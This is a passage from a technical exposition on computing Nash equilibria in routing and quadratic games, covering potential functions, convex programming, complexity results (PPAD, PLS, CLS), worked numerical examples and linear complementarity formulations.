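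When players have different origins or destinations, the total delay can be higher than at the Wardrop equilibrium. In an example from Cominetti and colleagues, player 1 sends 2 units over links 1 and 2, and player 2 sends 3 units over links 2 and 3. The delays are x₁, x₂ and 2x₃. At the minimum of P, player 1 sends 12/23 of a unit over the shared link and player 2 sends 44/23. The total delay is about 10.48, compared with 10 at the Wardrop equilibrium, which is also the optimum. Together the players send too much over the shared link because each ignores the delay it causes the other.

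The potential also bounds the total cost of an equilibrium. With K players, P is between (K + 1)/(2K) times the total cost and the total cost itself. The equilibrium minimises P, so its total cost is at most 2K/(K + 1) times the optimum, or 4/3 times for two players. Cominetti and colleagues improve this factor to (3K + 1)/(2K + 2), which is 7/6 for two players and approaches 3/2 as K grows. For Wardrop equilibria with linear delays, the largest possible ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is 4/3, and the two-link example reaches it.

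### Why some papers claim only an approximation

Cominetti and colleagues state that minimising P approximates an equilibrium in polynomial time. They add that one cannot expect more because "an equilibrium may require irrational numbers". Later papers on exact algorithms repeat that convex programming gives only approximate equilibria in this case.

This is too pessimistic for linear delays with rational coefficients. Minimising P is then a convex quadratic programme, so the algorithm of Kozlov and colleagues finds an exact rational equilibrium, such as the fractions with denominator 23 above, in polynomial time on any network. General methods for convex programmes only approximate the minimum, which probably explains the weaker claim. Equilibria can be irrational when delays are nonlinear.

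Huang's *Collusion in Atomic Splittable Routing Games* gives a more direct exact method for some of these games. All players must share an origin and a destination, and the network must be "well-designed", meaning that the cost-minimising flow does not fall on any link when total traffic grows. Networks built by joining links end to end or side by side always meet this second condition. Huang describes the algorithm as the first to find exact equilibria for a non-trivial class of these games, although the 1979 result already covered them. The new algorithm adds an explicit construction that builds up the players' flows together.

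Suppose two players send 4 units and 2 units over links with delays x and x + 3.

1. Treat the players as identical and increase their joint traffic from zero. Each player's marginal cost is 3x/2 on the first link and 3 + 3x/2 on the second. All the traffic therefore takes the first link until it carries 2 units, and any further traffic splits evenly.
2. Stop when the joint traffic reaches 4 units, which is enough for the smaller player. The links then carry 3 units and 1 unit. Assign half of each, (1.5, 0.5), to the smaller player and freeze it.
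3. Treat the frozen traffic as a fixed addition to the delays, and continue with the larger player alone. This player already has (1.5, 0.5) and needs 2 more units, which split evenly to give (2.5, 1.5).

At the end, the larger player's marginal cost is 6.5 on both links and the smaller player's is 5.5 on both, so neither can gain by moving traffic.

### Curved delays

Road traffic rarely has linear delays. A standard formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads, for example, is a polynomial of degree 4. With a curved delay c(x), player i's marginal cost on a link is c(x) + x_i c′(x), where x_i is that player's traffic on it. The rate at which player j's traffic changes this is

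c′(x) + x_i c″(x),

while player i's traffic changes player j's marginal cost at the rate c′(x) + x_j c″(x). As in Cournot competition with a nonlinear price, these match only where c″ is zero or the two players send the same amount over the link.

Suppose the only alternative to this link has a constant delay, so only this link affects the test. If its delay is x⁴ and the players send 1 unit and 2 units, the two rates are 216 and 324, so the test fails. Fixed weights cannot correct this, because the test requires them to be equal when the players send equal amounts, and equal weights leave the two rates different.

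A game with quadratic delays can sometimes have a convex quadratic potential too. For example, if two players each send one unit over two links with delays x² and x² + 1, the cubic terms in their costs cancel and the game has such a potential. This cancellation depends on both delays having the same x² coefficient.

Identical players are easier to deal with. If K players have the same origin, destination and demand, Cominetti and colleagues find an equilibrium by choosing the total traffic to minimise

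Σ_e [ x_e c_e(x_e) + (K − 1) ∫₀^{x_e} c_e(t) dt ]

and dividing it equally. The slope of each term is K c_e + x_e c_e′, which is K times the marginal cost of a player who carries x_e/K. The programme is convex if the delays are increasing and convex. Suppose two players send one unit each over links with delays x² and 2. The total on the first link is then 1, so each player sends half a unit over it. If the second delay is 1 instead of 2, the total is 1/√2, which is irrational.

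Cominetti and colleagues conclude that such a game is a potential game, but it generally has no exact potential. Their function depends only on total traffic and matches the players' incentives only when the players divide the traffic equally. When the division is unequal, the two rates above differ.

When players are not identical, a game may have several separate equilibria. *Equilibria of Atomic Flow Games are not Unique* (Bhaskar, Fleischer and colleagues) proves this and lists cases where the equilibrium is known to be unique, such as polynomial delays of degree at most 3. *Equilibrium Computation in Atomic Splittable Routing Games with Convex Cost Functions* (Bhaskar and Lolakapuri, 2018) constructs a four-player game with exactly three equilibria. No convex programme can have exactly these three points as its solutions, because the solutions of a convex programme form a convex set.

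### Algorithms for curved delays

*Computing Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games with Convex Costs* (2018) approximates an equilibrium for convex delays by making players send traffic in packets of a fixed size. If the packets are small enough, an equilibrium of the packet game is an ε-equilibrium of the original game. However, the running time depends on the number of packets, which can be exponential in the number of digits in the demands.

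Bhaskar and Lolakapuri instead search for the players' marginal costs at equilibrium, when all traffic runs over parallel links between two points. Suppose we guess a marginal cost M_i for each player. If k players use a link, adding up their equilibrium conditions gives

k c(x) + x c′(x) = Σ M_i,

where the sum covers those k players. The left-hand side increases with x, so binary search finds the total traffic x. Player i's share is then (M_i − c(x))/c′(x). Adding up each player's shares over all the links shows what demands the guess corresponds to.

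Raising one player's M_i increases that player's demand and no one else's, so the algorithm can use a nested search. For each trial value of M₁, it finds the values for the other players that give them the right demands, then checks player 1's demand and adjusts M₁. Each additional player adds a layer of search, so the running time is polynomial for a fixed number of players but exponential in that number.

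A second algorithm takes time exponential in the number of links instead. On parallel links, a player with a larger demand uses every link that a player with a smaller demand uses, so with m links the players use at most m different sets of links. Replacing the demands of players who use the same set with their average does not change the total traffic on any link. The algorithm tries every way of grouping the players and searches for one marginal cost per group.

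This gives the total traffic h_e on each link, and Bhaskar and Lolakapuri recover the individual flows by convex quadratic programming, using a result implicit in work by Swamy. Once the totals are known, player i's marginal cost on link e is c_e(h_e) + c_e′(h_e)x_ie, which is linear in x_ie. The player's equilibrium flow therefore minimises

Σ_e [ c_e(h_e)x_ie + ½c_e′(h_e)x_ie² ]

over the player's own strategy set. In the example with delays x² and 2, where the first link carries 1 unit in total, each player minimises y + y² + 2(1 − y), which gives y = ½ as before. Curved delays thus make the totals hard to find, but not the division of those totals among the players.

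On general networks, Bhaskar and Lolakapuri (2018) prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium in which every player's cost is at most a given number C. Their proof encodes the subset-sum problem by linking copies of their game with three equilibria, one copy for each number in the list. Two players pass through every copy. In each copy, one equilibrium has a lower cost for the first player and another has a lower cost for the second, by amounts proportional to the copy's number. Both players can keep their costs within C only if the numbers split into two groups with equal sums. The result leaves open how hard it is to find an equilibrium when there is no limit on the players' costs.

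### Delays that differ between players

The same road may delay lorries more than vans. Suppose player i's delay on link e is a_ie x_e + b_ie. The game still has a potential if only the constants b_ie differ between players, because they affect only its linear part. It usually has none when the slopes a_ie differ, because player j's traffic changes player i's marginal cost at the rate a_ie, while player i's traffic changes player j's at the rate a_je.

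With only two parallel links, weighting the players' costs always gives a convex potential. Each player decides only how much to send over the first link, and any other player's traffic on that link changes player i's marginal cost at the rate a_i1 + a_i2. Dividing player i's cost by this sum makes all these rates equal to 1, which makes the game a potential game with a convex potential.

With three or more parallel links, the players' slopes must be proportional. For example, if player 1's slopes are 1, 1 and 1, and player 2's are 1, 1 and 2, no weights work, because player 2 would need the same weight as player 1 on the first two links and half that weight on the third.

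*Equilibrium Computation in Resource Allocation Games* (Harks and Tan-Timmermans, 2016) nevertheless gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing exact equilibria when each player divides a demand among single resources, such as parallel links or servers, however the slopes differ. The algorithm also uses packets, but it starts with large ones and repeatedly halves them.

1. Start with packets larger than any player's demand, and no traffic.
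2. Halve the packet size and find an equilibrium for the new size. With m resources and n players, no player's traffic on any resource needs to change by more than 2m²n of the old packets. The algorithm therefore fixes most of the traffic in place and redistributes only the rest.
3. If a player still has at least one packet of demand left to place, add a packet on that player's cheapest resource. Then let players move single packets until nobody can gain.
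4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the packets are small enough to show which resources each player uses in the exact equilibrium. Then solve linear equations for the exact amounts.

Step 4 works because the exact equilibrium is unique and rational. A bound on its denominators gives a known minimum for any nonzero amount that a player places on a resource. With packets of size k, the packet equilibrium is within nm(m − 1)k of the exact one for every player and resource. Once this error is small compared with the minimum, any amount below a certain threshold in the packet equilibrium must be zero in the exact one.

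The number of halvings grows only with the number of digits in the data. But the bound on the running time includes the factor n⁵m¹⁰, which is 10¹⁵ for ten players and ten resources. When the slopes are the same for every player, a quadratic programme is more practical.

### From routing to Cournot competition

Harks and Tan-Timmermans use the same algorithm for firms that sell in several markets. In market e, firm i receives a price of s_ie − r_ie x_e, where x_e is the total amount sold there, and producing q units in total costs the firm c_i q². If the slopes r_ie are the same for every firm, the game has the concave potential that Abolhassani and colleagues used. If they differ, weighting the firms' payoffs can give a potential only when, for every pair of firms, the ratio of their slopes is the same in every market they share.

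The transformation treats each market as a resource whose delay is minus the price. A routing player has a fixed demand, but a firm chooses how much to produce. The construction therefore gives firm i a demand d_i larger than it would ever want to sell, and a private resource that absorbs the units it does not make. If the firm makes q units, the private resource receives d_i − q. With a delay of c_i(t − 2d_i) when it carries t units, its cost is

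(d_i − q) · c_i(−d_i − q) = c_i q² − c_i d_i².

This is the production cost minus a constant. Adding the same large number to every delay makes them all non-negative without changing anyone's incentives, because each player's total demand is fixed.

For example, suppose a single firm sells q units at a price of 10 − q and has a cost of q². In the routing game, the firm splits a demand of 10 between the market, which carries q and has a delay of q − 10, and a private resource, which carries t = 10 − q and has a delay of t − 20. The marginal costs, 2q − 10 and 2t − 20, are equal when q = 2.5 and t = 7.5. The firm's profit, q(10 − q) − q², is also highest at q = 2.5.

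The packet bounds carry over to firms that must sell whole units. With n firms and m markets, total sales in each market differ from those in the continuous equilibrium by at most n(m + n − 1). Michael Todd had proved a tighter bound of n/2 for a single market with a common linear price.

### Player-specific delays on general networks

That result requires single-resource strategies. Klimm and Warode (2020), in *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, prove that finding an equilibrium on a general network with player-specific linear delays is PPAD-complete. The problem remains PPAD-complete even with two players and a network that can be drawn without crossing links. Their proof converts two-player games with payoffs of 0 or 1 into routing games.

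The proof that the problem belongs to PPAD starts with no traffic and raises all the demands in proportion. As long as each player keeps using the same links, the equilibrium is determined by the same linear equations and moves along a straight line. When a player starts or stops using a link, the equations change and the path changes direction. With player-specific slopes, the demands sometimes have to fall for a while before they can rise again, and the path may have exponentially many pieces.

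When all players have the same delays, the demands never need to fall. Klimm and Warode can then list the equilibria for every level of demand, except in degenerate cases, in time polynomial in the length of the list. This is useful when traffic fluctuates, because a quadratic programme gives the equilibrium for only one level of demand.

Klimm and Warode show that computing a Wardrop equilibrium is also PPAD-complete when different classes of small users have different linear delays, so the hardness does not come from the players' size. If all small users have the same delays, minimising Σ_e ∫₀^{x_e} c_e(t) dt finds a Wardrop equilibrium. This is a convex programme for any increasing delays, including nonlinear ones.

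## When the potential is not concave

A game can have an exact quadratic potential and still not reduce to a convex programme. Suppose two neighbouring radio stations each choose a transmitting power between 0 and 1. More power reaches more listeners, but each station's signal also drowns out part of the other's. Their payoffs are

u₁ = x₁ − ½x₁² − 2x₁x₂

u₂ = x₂ − ½x₂² − 2x₁x₂.

Each station's payoff is concave in its own power, and the interactions are symmetric, so the game has the potential Φ = x₁ + x₂ − ½x₁² − ½x₂² − 2x₁x₂. The quadratic part of Φ is −½xᵀQx, where Q has 1s on the diagonal and 2s off it. Φ is not concave because the eigenvalues of Q are 3 and −1, and one of them is negative.

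A station's best response is 1 − 2x_j, or zero if that number is negative. This gives three equilibria.

| Equilibrium | Station 1's payoff | Station 2's payoff | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1/3, 1/3) | 1/18 | 1/18 | 1/3 |

### What a local solver returns

A solver built for convex programmes may reject this matrix, or it may return one of the three points without a warning. The first-order method from earlier, with steps of ¼ times the slope, converges to (1/3, 1/3) from (0, 0) or (1, 1). It reaches (1, 0) from (0.4, 0.3), and (0, 1) from (0.3, 0.4). Each step enlarges the difference between the two powers by a quarter, so if they differ at the start, the station with less power eventually goes silent.

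The point (1/3, 1/3) is a saddle. If one station alone changes its power by t, its payoff and Φ both fall by ½t². If one station lowers its power by t and the other raises its power by t, Φ rises by t². A solver can stop near the saddle even when it starts with slightly unequal powers. From (0.001, 0), both slopes of Φ are below 0.01 after four steps, at about (0.333, 0.331), and a solver with that tolerance would stop there.

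The result depends on the method as well as the starting point. If the stations start at (0, 0) and take turns switching to their best responses, station 1 moves to full power and station 2 stays at zero.

### Equilibria and KKT points

All three equilibria satisfy the KKT conditions for maximising Φ, and no other point does. In general, if each payoff is concave in the player's own strategy, the equilibria are exactly the KKT points of Φ. Each constraint involves only one player, so the conditions split into one group per player. The slope of Φ in x_i equals the slope of u_i in x_i, so player i's group is the KKT conditions of player i's own problem with the other strategies fixed. That problem is a convex programme, so the conditions hold exactly when x_i is a best response.

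Without concavity in a player's own strategy, a KKT point may not be an equilibrium. For example, if a single player chooses x between 0 and 1 and receives x², then x = 0 is a KKT point, but the best choice is x = 1. This payoff is quasiconcave, which for a single number means that it never falls and then rises. *On search of Nash equilibrium in quasiconcave quadratic games* (Minarchenko, 2023) gives an algorithm for quadratic games with non-concave payoffs that either converges to an equilibrium or reports that none exists. Quasiconcavity simplifies some of its stages.

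### Finding the highest potential

When Φ is not concave, finding an equilibrium is a different task from finding the maximum of Φ. Finding the maximum is NP-hard. Pardalos and Vavasis proved that minimising a quadratic function under general linear constraints is NP-hard even if its matrix has only one negative eigenvalue. Such a quadratic programme is equivalent to a game with a single player whose payoff is not concave.

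The problem is also NP-hard when every payoff is concave in the player's own strategy, as the subset-sum problem shows. Given positive whole numbers a₁, …, a_n and a target m, let n players choose numbers x_i between 0 and 1, and write S = a₁x₁ + … + a_n x_n. Everybody receives

Φ = −(S − m)² − Σ x_i(1 − x_i).

The coefficient of x_i² is 1 − a_i², which is never positive, so the payoff is concave in each player's own strategy. Φ is never positive either. It is zero only if every x_i is 0 or 1 and the numbers a_i for which x_i = 1 add up to m.

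Fearnley, Goldberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Complexity of Computing KKT Solutions of Quadratic Programs*, recount earlier proofs that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given point is a local optimum of a quadratic over a box. Checking whether a point is an equilibrium is easier, because it takes only one best-response computation per player.

### Finding any equilibrium

A KKT point exists when the strategy sets are compact, for two reasons. First, taking a small step uphill and then moving to the nearest feasible point maps the strategy set continuously to itself, so by Brouwer's theorem some point stays fixed, and that point is a KKT point. This puts the problem of finding one in PPAD. Second, each step that moves the point raises Φ, which cannot rise forever. This also puts the problem in PLS (polynomial local search), the class of problems of finding a candidate with no better neighbour.

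Daskalakis and Papadimitriou introduced the class CLS (continuous local search) in 2011 for problems that both arguments cover. Later work showed that CLS contains exactly the problems in both PPAD and PLS. Fearnley and colleagues proved that finding a KKT point of a quadratic function over the box [0, 1]ⁿ is CLS-complete. Like PPAD-completeness, CLS-completeness is evidence that a problem is hard, but not a proof.

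Their proof turns a circuit, a sequence of simple arithmetic steps, into a quadratic function to minimise. In a toy version, the circuit computes x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and then x₄ = −2x₃, and we want the inputs between 0 and 1 that minimise x₄. The quadratic is

(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)² + δ(x₄ + 2x₃)² + δ²x₄,

where δ is a tiny positive number and x₃ and x₄ are free. The squares penalise arithmetic errors, and the last term rewards a low output. That reward pushes x₄ slightly below its correct value, which in turn makes x₃ too large by δ². This error gives the quadratic a slope of −2δ² in x₁ and in x₂, which is δ² times the slope of the circuit's output. The only KKT point therefore has x₁ = x₂ = 1, the correct answer.

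Circuits with only linear steps are easy to minimise. The hard cases arise when the intermediate variables are also restricted to [0, 1], which truncates sums outside this range. Circuits built from these truncated steps can simulate functions whose KKT points are known to be CLS-hard to find.

### Which games are hard

Fearnley and colleagues' result applies to games with continuous strategies, although they remark that it has no implications for games because their quadratic contains squares. Their remark is true of finite games with mixed strategies, whose expected payoffs contain no squares of a player's own probabilities. But every square in their final construction has a non-negative coefficient. If we assign each variable to a separate player and make everyone's payoff the negative of the quadratic, each payoff is concave in the player's own strategy, and the equilibria are the KKT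 points. Finding an exact equilibrium is therefore CLS-complete even when all players share the same payoff and each chooses one number between 0 and 1.

At least one KKT point always has short rational coordinates, so the answer can be written down compactly. The difficulty is computing it to high accuracy. Fearnley and colleagues cite a 1998 algorithm by Ye whose running time grows only slightly faster than 1/ε. This is fast enough for moderate accuracy, but each extra decimal digit multiplies the work by a little more than ten. With a concave potential, each extra digit adds roughly the same amount of work as the one before.

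### Mixed strategies in finite games

The expected potential of a finite game is linear in each player's own probabilities, so it is concave only if the interactions between players vanish for all feasible changes in those probabilities. In that case, no player's best option depends on what the others do. Otherwise, the game may have several equilibria with different potentials.

For example, two friends choose between two cafés. Each receives 2 if they meet at the first, 1 if they meet at the second, and 0 if they go to different cafés. If they choose the first with probabilities p and q, the potential is Φ = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The equilibria are (1, 1), (0, 0) and (1/3, 1/3), where Φ is 2, 1 and 2/3. A gradient method that starts with both probabilities below 1/3 ends at (0, 0), where both friends choose the second café.

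We can easily find an equilibrium of this game by picking the outcome with the highest potential from a table of four. With 50 players and two options each, the table has about 10¹⁵ entries, even if the game has a short description, such as a road network. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in 2004 that finding an equilibrium in which no player randomises is PLS-complete for congestion games.

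Allowing mixed strategies adds equilibria, so finding an equilibrium might be easier. *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2020) showed that this task is CLS-complete. The proof needs payoffs that depend on five players at once, which makes the potential a polynomial of degree 5.

Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, prove that finding an equilibrium can be CLS-complete even when players interact only in pairs. They show this for network coordination games in which each player has two options and plays a common-payoff game with each neighbour. The potential in these games is a quadratic that contains products of different players' probabilities but no squares. Finding an equilibrium is also CLS-complete in a routing game where each player must choose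 a single path and each link's delay is proportional to its traffic. If players could divide their traffic among paths, solving a convex quadratic programme would give an exact equilibrium.

The proof starts from a quadratic with squared terms and replaces each x² by a product of two copies of x. If the copies differ, a solution of the new problem may not solve the original one, so the proof adds control variables. If some control variable is strictly between 0 and 1 at an equilibrium, the copies linked to it agree and give a KKT point of the original quadratic. If all the control variables are 0 or 1, they encode the answer to a search over a fine grid, from which we can also recover a KKT point.

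### Large and small coefficients

For quadratics without squared terms, the hardness depends on large coefficients. Suppose 50 players each choose between 0 and 1, and all coefficients are whole numbers of at most 100 in absolute value. Start from any choices, and let players switch one at a time whenever this raises Φ. Each switch raises Φ by at least 1. There are 50 linear terms and 1,225 products, so Φ can rise by at most 127,500, and the players reach an equilibrium within 127,500 switches.

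This shortcut fails when the potential contains squares, because there may be no equilibrium at which everyone chooses 0 or 1. Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Ioannidis (2026) prove in *The Complexity of KKT Points of Quadratic Programs with Polynomially-Bounded Coefficients* that finding a KKT point is then CLS-complete even if all coefficients are small whole numbers. They replace each tiny coefficient with a chain of extra variables linked by squares such as (2u₁ − u₂)². If the variables at the two ends of the chain are 1 and 0, the links settle at 1/3, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. A chain of 50 variables can therefore reproduce an effect as small as 2⁻⁴⁸. The squares have non-negative coefficients, so the result covers games whose payoffs are concave in each player's own strategy.

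### Symmetric and perfect equilibria

Finding a symmetric equilibrium can be hard even in a game where finding some equilibrium is easy. Ghosh and Hollender (2024), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs*, study two players who have the same options and always receive the same payoff, which does not change if they swap choices. The largest entry of the payoff matrix A gives an equilibrium, but the players may have to choose different options. In a symmetric equilibrium, both players use the same probabilities x, and x is a KKT point of maximising xᵀAx over all probability vectors. Ghosh and Hollender prove that finding a symmetric equilibrium is CLS-complete. If ε is not too small, gradient steps find a symmetric ε-equilibrium in polynomial time.

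Another reason to be selective is that some equilibria depend on nobody making a mistake. Suppose two players each receive 1 if both choose A, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching alone, and a gradient method that starts there never leaves. But if each player chooses A by mistake with some small probability, the other strictly prefers A. Reinhard Selten's definition of perfect equilibrium excludes such cases. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of games in which players must choose every option with at least some small probability, as that minimum shrinks to zero.

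In *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026) build the same minimum probability into gradient steps to show that finding a perfect equilibrium is in CLS for polymatrix games with a potential, where players interact only in pairs. When payoffs depend on three players at once, even verifying that a given equilibrium is perfect is NP-hard. In some three-player games, an approximate perfect equilibrium is far from every exact one unless the minimum probability is doubly exponentially small.

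### Improving the local search

In practice we can run a local solver from many starting points and keep the equilibrium with the highest potential. This finds several equilibria with little computation but doesn't prove that the best of them is the global maximum.

We can also build the local search from convex quadratic programmes. Minarchenko uses a decomposition of the potential into a concave part and a convex part. For the radio stations, let s = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂. Then

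Φ = s − ¾s² + ¼v².

Only the last term is convex. One standard method replaces that term with its tangent at the current point, maximises the resulting concave function, and repeats. Starting from (0.4, 0.3), the method gives (0.7, 0), then (0.9, 0), then (0.97, 0), and converges to (1, 0). The tangent never lies above the convex term, so Φ cannot decrease between rounds.

When each player's strategy is a list of probabilities, regret matching⁺ is another option. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that it finds approximate KKT points of any smooth objective, not just the potential of a finite game. With suitable starting regrets, the bound on the number of rounds is again of order 1/ε⁴. They also cite benchmark tests in which regret matching⁺ clearly outperformed gradient methods.

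### Searching for the global maximum

Branch and bound divides the strategy set into pieces and computes an upper bound on Φ in each. It discards any piece whose bound is below the best value found so far. For the radio stations, we can get an upper bound on an interval by replacing ¼v² with the straight line joining its values at the endpoints.

| Range of v | Upper limit on Φ | Decision |
|---|---|---|
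| −1 to 1 | 0.583 | Split |
| 0 to 1 | 0.521 | Split |
| 0 to ½ | 0.396 | Discard |
| ½ to 1 | 0.505 | Split again or stop |

The point (1, 0) gives Φ = 0.5, and by symmetry negative values of v give the same limits, so after these splits the maximum is between 0.5 and 0.505. One more split lowers the upper limit to 0.501. Here Φ curves upwards in only one direction, so we only have to divide a line. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of such directions.

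A mixed-integer linear programme can also find the maximum. If the maximum exists, it occurs at a KKT point. The KKT conditions are linear except for the rule that each constraint must hold with equality or have a multiplier of zero, and a binary variable for each constraint can choose between these. If Ax ≤ d lists all the constraints and λ their multipliers, every KKT point also satisfies

Φ = ½(bᵀx + dᵀλ),

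because the earlier derivation of this formula did not use concavity. We can therefore maximise a linear function subject to linear constraints and binary choices, given upper bounds on the multipliers. If each payoff is concave in the player's own strategy, every feasible point of this programme is an equilibrium, so we can also use it to find the best equilibrium by some other linear criterion. The solver may still have to examine exponentially many combinations of binary choices.

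*When MILP Beats QP* (2026) instead approximates each product of two continuous variables by a piecewise linear function, which a mixed-integer linear programme can represent. Its test problems come from QPLIB (*A Library of Quadratic Programming Instances*), a standard collection of 319 discrete and 134 continuous problems. Only 15 met the requirements, which included at most 200 variables, at most 200 constraints and no squared terms. Because the method only approximates the potential, a modeller who uses it should check the players' best responses in the original game.

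### When only a few eigenvalues are negative

Vavasis showed how to approximate the maximum efficiently when the number of negative eigenvalues is small and fixed. The method resembles the branch-and-bound example, but it uses a grid chosen in advance. If we divide the range of v from −1 to 1 into k equal intervals, the straight lines overestimate ¼v² by at most 1/(4k²). With k = 10, solving one convex quadratic programme for each interval finds a point where Φ is within 0.0025 of its maximum, so this point is a 0.0025-equilibrium. With r negative eigenvalues, a grid with ten intervals in each direction has 10ʳ cells, so the method is practical only if r is small.

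The same technique can find equilibria in games that have no potential. *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* (Pollatos and Kontogiannis, 2026) applies it to a game in which two players each divide a fixed number of soldiers among several battlefields. The method adds up what each player could gain by switching strategy alone, and minimises this sum instead of maximising a potential. The sum is never negative and is zero exactly at the equilibria.

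Extra variables with linear constraints represent the players' best-response payoffs, so the only nonlinear part of the objective is the sum of the players' actual payoffs. Suppose this sum consists of terms that each depend on only one player's strategy, plus r products of a linear function of player 1's strategy and a linear function of player 2's. Each product αβ equals ¼(α + β)² − ¼(α − β)², so it adds only one direction with the wrong curvature. For any fixed r, Pollatos and Kontogiannis find an ε-equilibrium in time polynomial in the numbers of soldiers and battlefields and in 1/ε. Without a limit on r, the problem is PPAD-hard even with two battlefields.

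## When the game has no potential

A designer makes x₁ handbags and a copycat makes x₂ imitations. Imitations lower the price of the originals, but originals raise the price of imitations, because more people see the bag and want one like it. The payoffs are

u₁ = −x₁² − x₁x₂ + 5x₁

u₂ = −x₂² + x₁x₂.

The cross terms have opposite signs, so no positive weights give the game a potential. If a modeller maximised −½xᵀQx + bᵀx anyway, the cross terms would cancel and the solver would return (2.5, 0). This is not an equilibrium, because the copycat could gain about 1.56 by making 1.25 imitations. A different convex quadratic programme finds the equilibrium without requiring Q to be symmetric.

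### One programme for all the players' conditions

Outputs can't be negative. At an equilibrium, the slope of a player's payoff is therefore zero if that player's output is positive, and at most zero if the output is zero. The slopes are 5 − 2x₁ − x₂ for the designer and x₁ − 2x₂ for the copycat. With z = x, M = Q and q = −b, the vector Mz + q lists these slopes with their signs reversed, and the conditions become

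z ≥ 0, Mz + q ≥ 0, zᵀ(Mz + q) = 0.

Finding such a z is a linear complementarity problem. Neither z nor Mz + q has a negative entry, so the last equation holds only if each entry of z or the matching entry of Mz + q is zero.

To solve the problem, we minimise zᵀ(Mz + q) subject to the two inequalities. The objective is never negative at a feasible point, and it is zero exactly where the third condition holds. For the designer and the copycat, the programme is to minimise

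2x₁² + 2x₂² − 5x₁

subject to 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 5, 2x₂ ≥ x₁ and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0. At (2, 1) the objective is 8 + 2 − 10 = 0, so this is an equilibrium. The designer earns 4 and the copycat earns 1.

Since zᵀMz = ½zᵀ(M + Mᵀ)z, the programme is convex whenever M + Mᵀ is positive semidefinite. In this game M + Mᵀ has 4s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The cross terms drop out of the objective but stay in the constraints, so this programme gets the right answer.

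A positive minimum would mean that the game has no equilibrium. But if M + Mᵀ is positive semidefinite and some point is feasible, the minimum is always zero. A quadratic function bounded below on a polyhedron attains its minimum there, so a minimiser z exists. Let v be the vector of multipliers for the constraints Mz + q ≥ 0.

1. By the KKT conditions, the vector g = Mz + q + Mᵀ(z − v) has no negative entries, zᵀg = 0 and vᵀ(Mz + q) = 0.
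2. Since v and g have no negative entries, vᵀg ≥ 0, and so (z − v)ᵀg ≤ 0.
3. Expanding the left-hand side gives zᵀ(Mz + q) + (z − v)ᵀM(z − v) ≤ 0. Neither term can be negative, so both are zero.

If M + Mᵀ is positive definite, step 3 also forces v = z. The solver's multipliers then equal the equilibrium values, which are 2 and 1 in the handbag game.

If no point is feasible, the game has no equilibrium. For example, if neither number can be negative in the earlier game with best responses x = y and y = x + 1, the programme requires both x ≥ y and y ≥ x + 1, which is impossible.

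### Adding linear constraints

Suppose Ax ≤ d collects all the other limits on the players' strategies, each involving only one player, and λ lists the multipliers. The KKT conditions now require

Qx − b + Aᵀλ ≥ 0 and d − Ax ≥ 0,

with the same complementarity as before. This is again a linear complementarity problem, with z = (x, λ) and q = (−b, d). The top rows of M are (Q, Aᵀ) and the bottom rows are (−A, 0). Because A appears once with each sign, it cancels:

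zᵀMz = xᵀQx + xᵀAᵀλ − λᵀAx = xᵀQx.

So we only have to test Q + Qᵀ, whatever the constraints are. The same cancellation works for equality constraints, whose multipliers can have either sign.

If the designer can make at most 1.5 bags, the programme is to minimise 2x₁² + 2x₂² − 5x₁ + 1.5λ subject to 2x₁ + x₂ + λ ≥ 5, 2x₂ ≥ x₁ and x₁ ≤ 1.5, with all variables nonnegative. The minimum is zero, at x₁ = 1.5, x₂ = 0.75 and λ = 1.25.

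By linear programming duality, the smallest possible value of the objective xᵀQx − bᵀx + dᵀλ for a fixed x is the KKT gap, the sum of what the players could gain if their payoffs kept their current slopes. The programme minimises this sum over x. If a solver stops at a feasible point where the objective is 0.01, no player can gain more than 0.01 by changing strategy alone.

When the coefficients are rational, the algorithm of Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan solves this programme exactly in polynomial time, so it finds an exact equilibrium even though the game has no potential.

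### Monotone games

Let F(x) be the players' payoff gradients, stacked and negated. A game is monotone if (F(x) − F(z))ᵀ(x − z) ≥ 0 for any two joint choices x and z. In a quadratic game F(x) = Qx − b, so the game is monotone whenever Q + Qᵀ is positive semidefinite. Rosen's uniqueness condition with equal weights is the strict version of monotonicity.

Every quadratic game with a concave exact potential is monotone. Every finite two-player zero-sum game with mixed strategies is also monotone, because Q₁₁ and Q₂₂ are zero and the interaction blocks cancel, which makes Q + Qᵀ zero. The programme then has no quadratic part, so it is linear. Some potential games are not monotone, such as the game between the two radio stations that drown each other out, because its potential is not concave.

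Monotonicity is less fragile than the existence of a potential, because it requires an inequality to hold rather than an equation. A game between three firms whose prices fall at rates 1, 2 and 3 has a weighted potential, but loses it if Q₃₂ rises from 3 to 4. If we divide each firm's payoff by its rate, the altered Q has 2s on the diagonal and 1s off it, except that the changed entry is 4/3. For this rescaled Q, Q + Qᵀ is still positive definite, so the quadratic programme still works.

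Weights can also make a game monotone. Suppose the rows of Q are (1, 4) and (0, 1). Then Q + Qᵀ has rows (2, 4) and (4, 2) and fails the test. Multiplying player 2's payoff by 5 changes these rows to (2, 4) and (4, 10), which pass. The requirement is linear in the weights, so one can search for them with a semidefinite programme. Some routing games with player-specific delays pass even without weights. With two players and linear delays, a game passes if the two players' slopes on each link differ by a factor of at most 13.9.

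### What a potential adds

A potential guarantees that players who take turns to switch to their best responses keep raising a single function. Monotonicity gives no such guarantee. In the handbag game, taking turns happens to work, and each round cuts the error to a quarter. But suppose two players choose numbers between −1 and 1 and receive

−½x² − 3xy and −½y² + 3xy.

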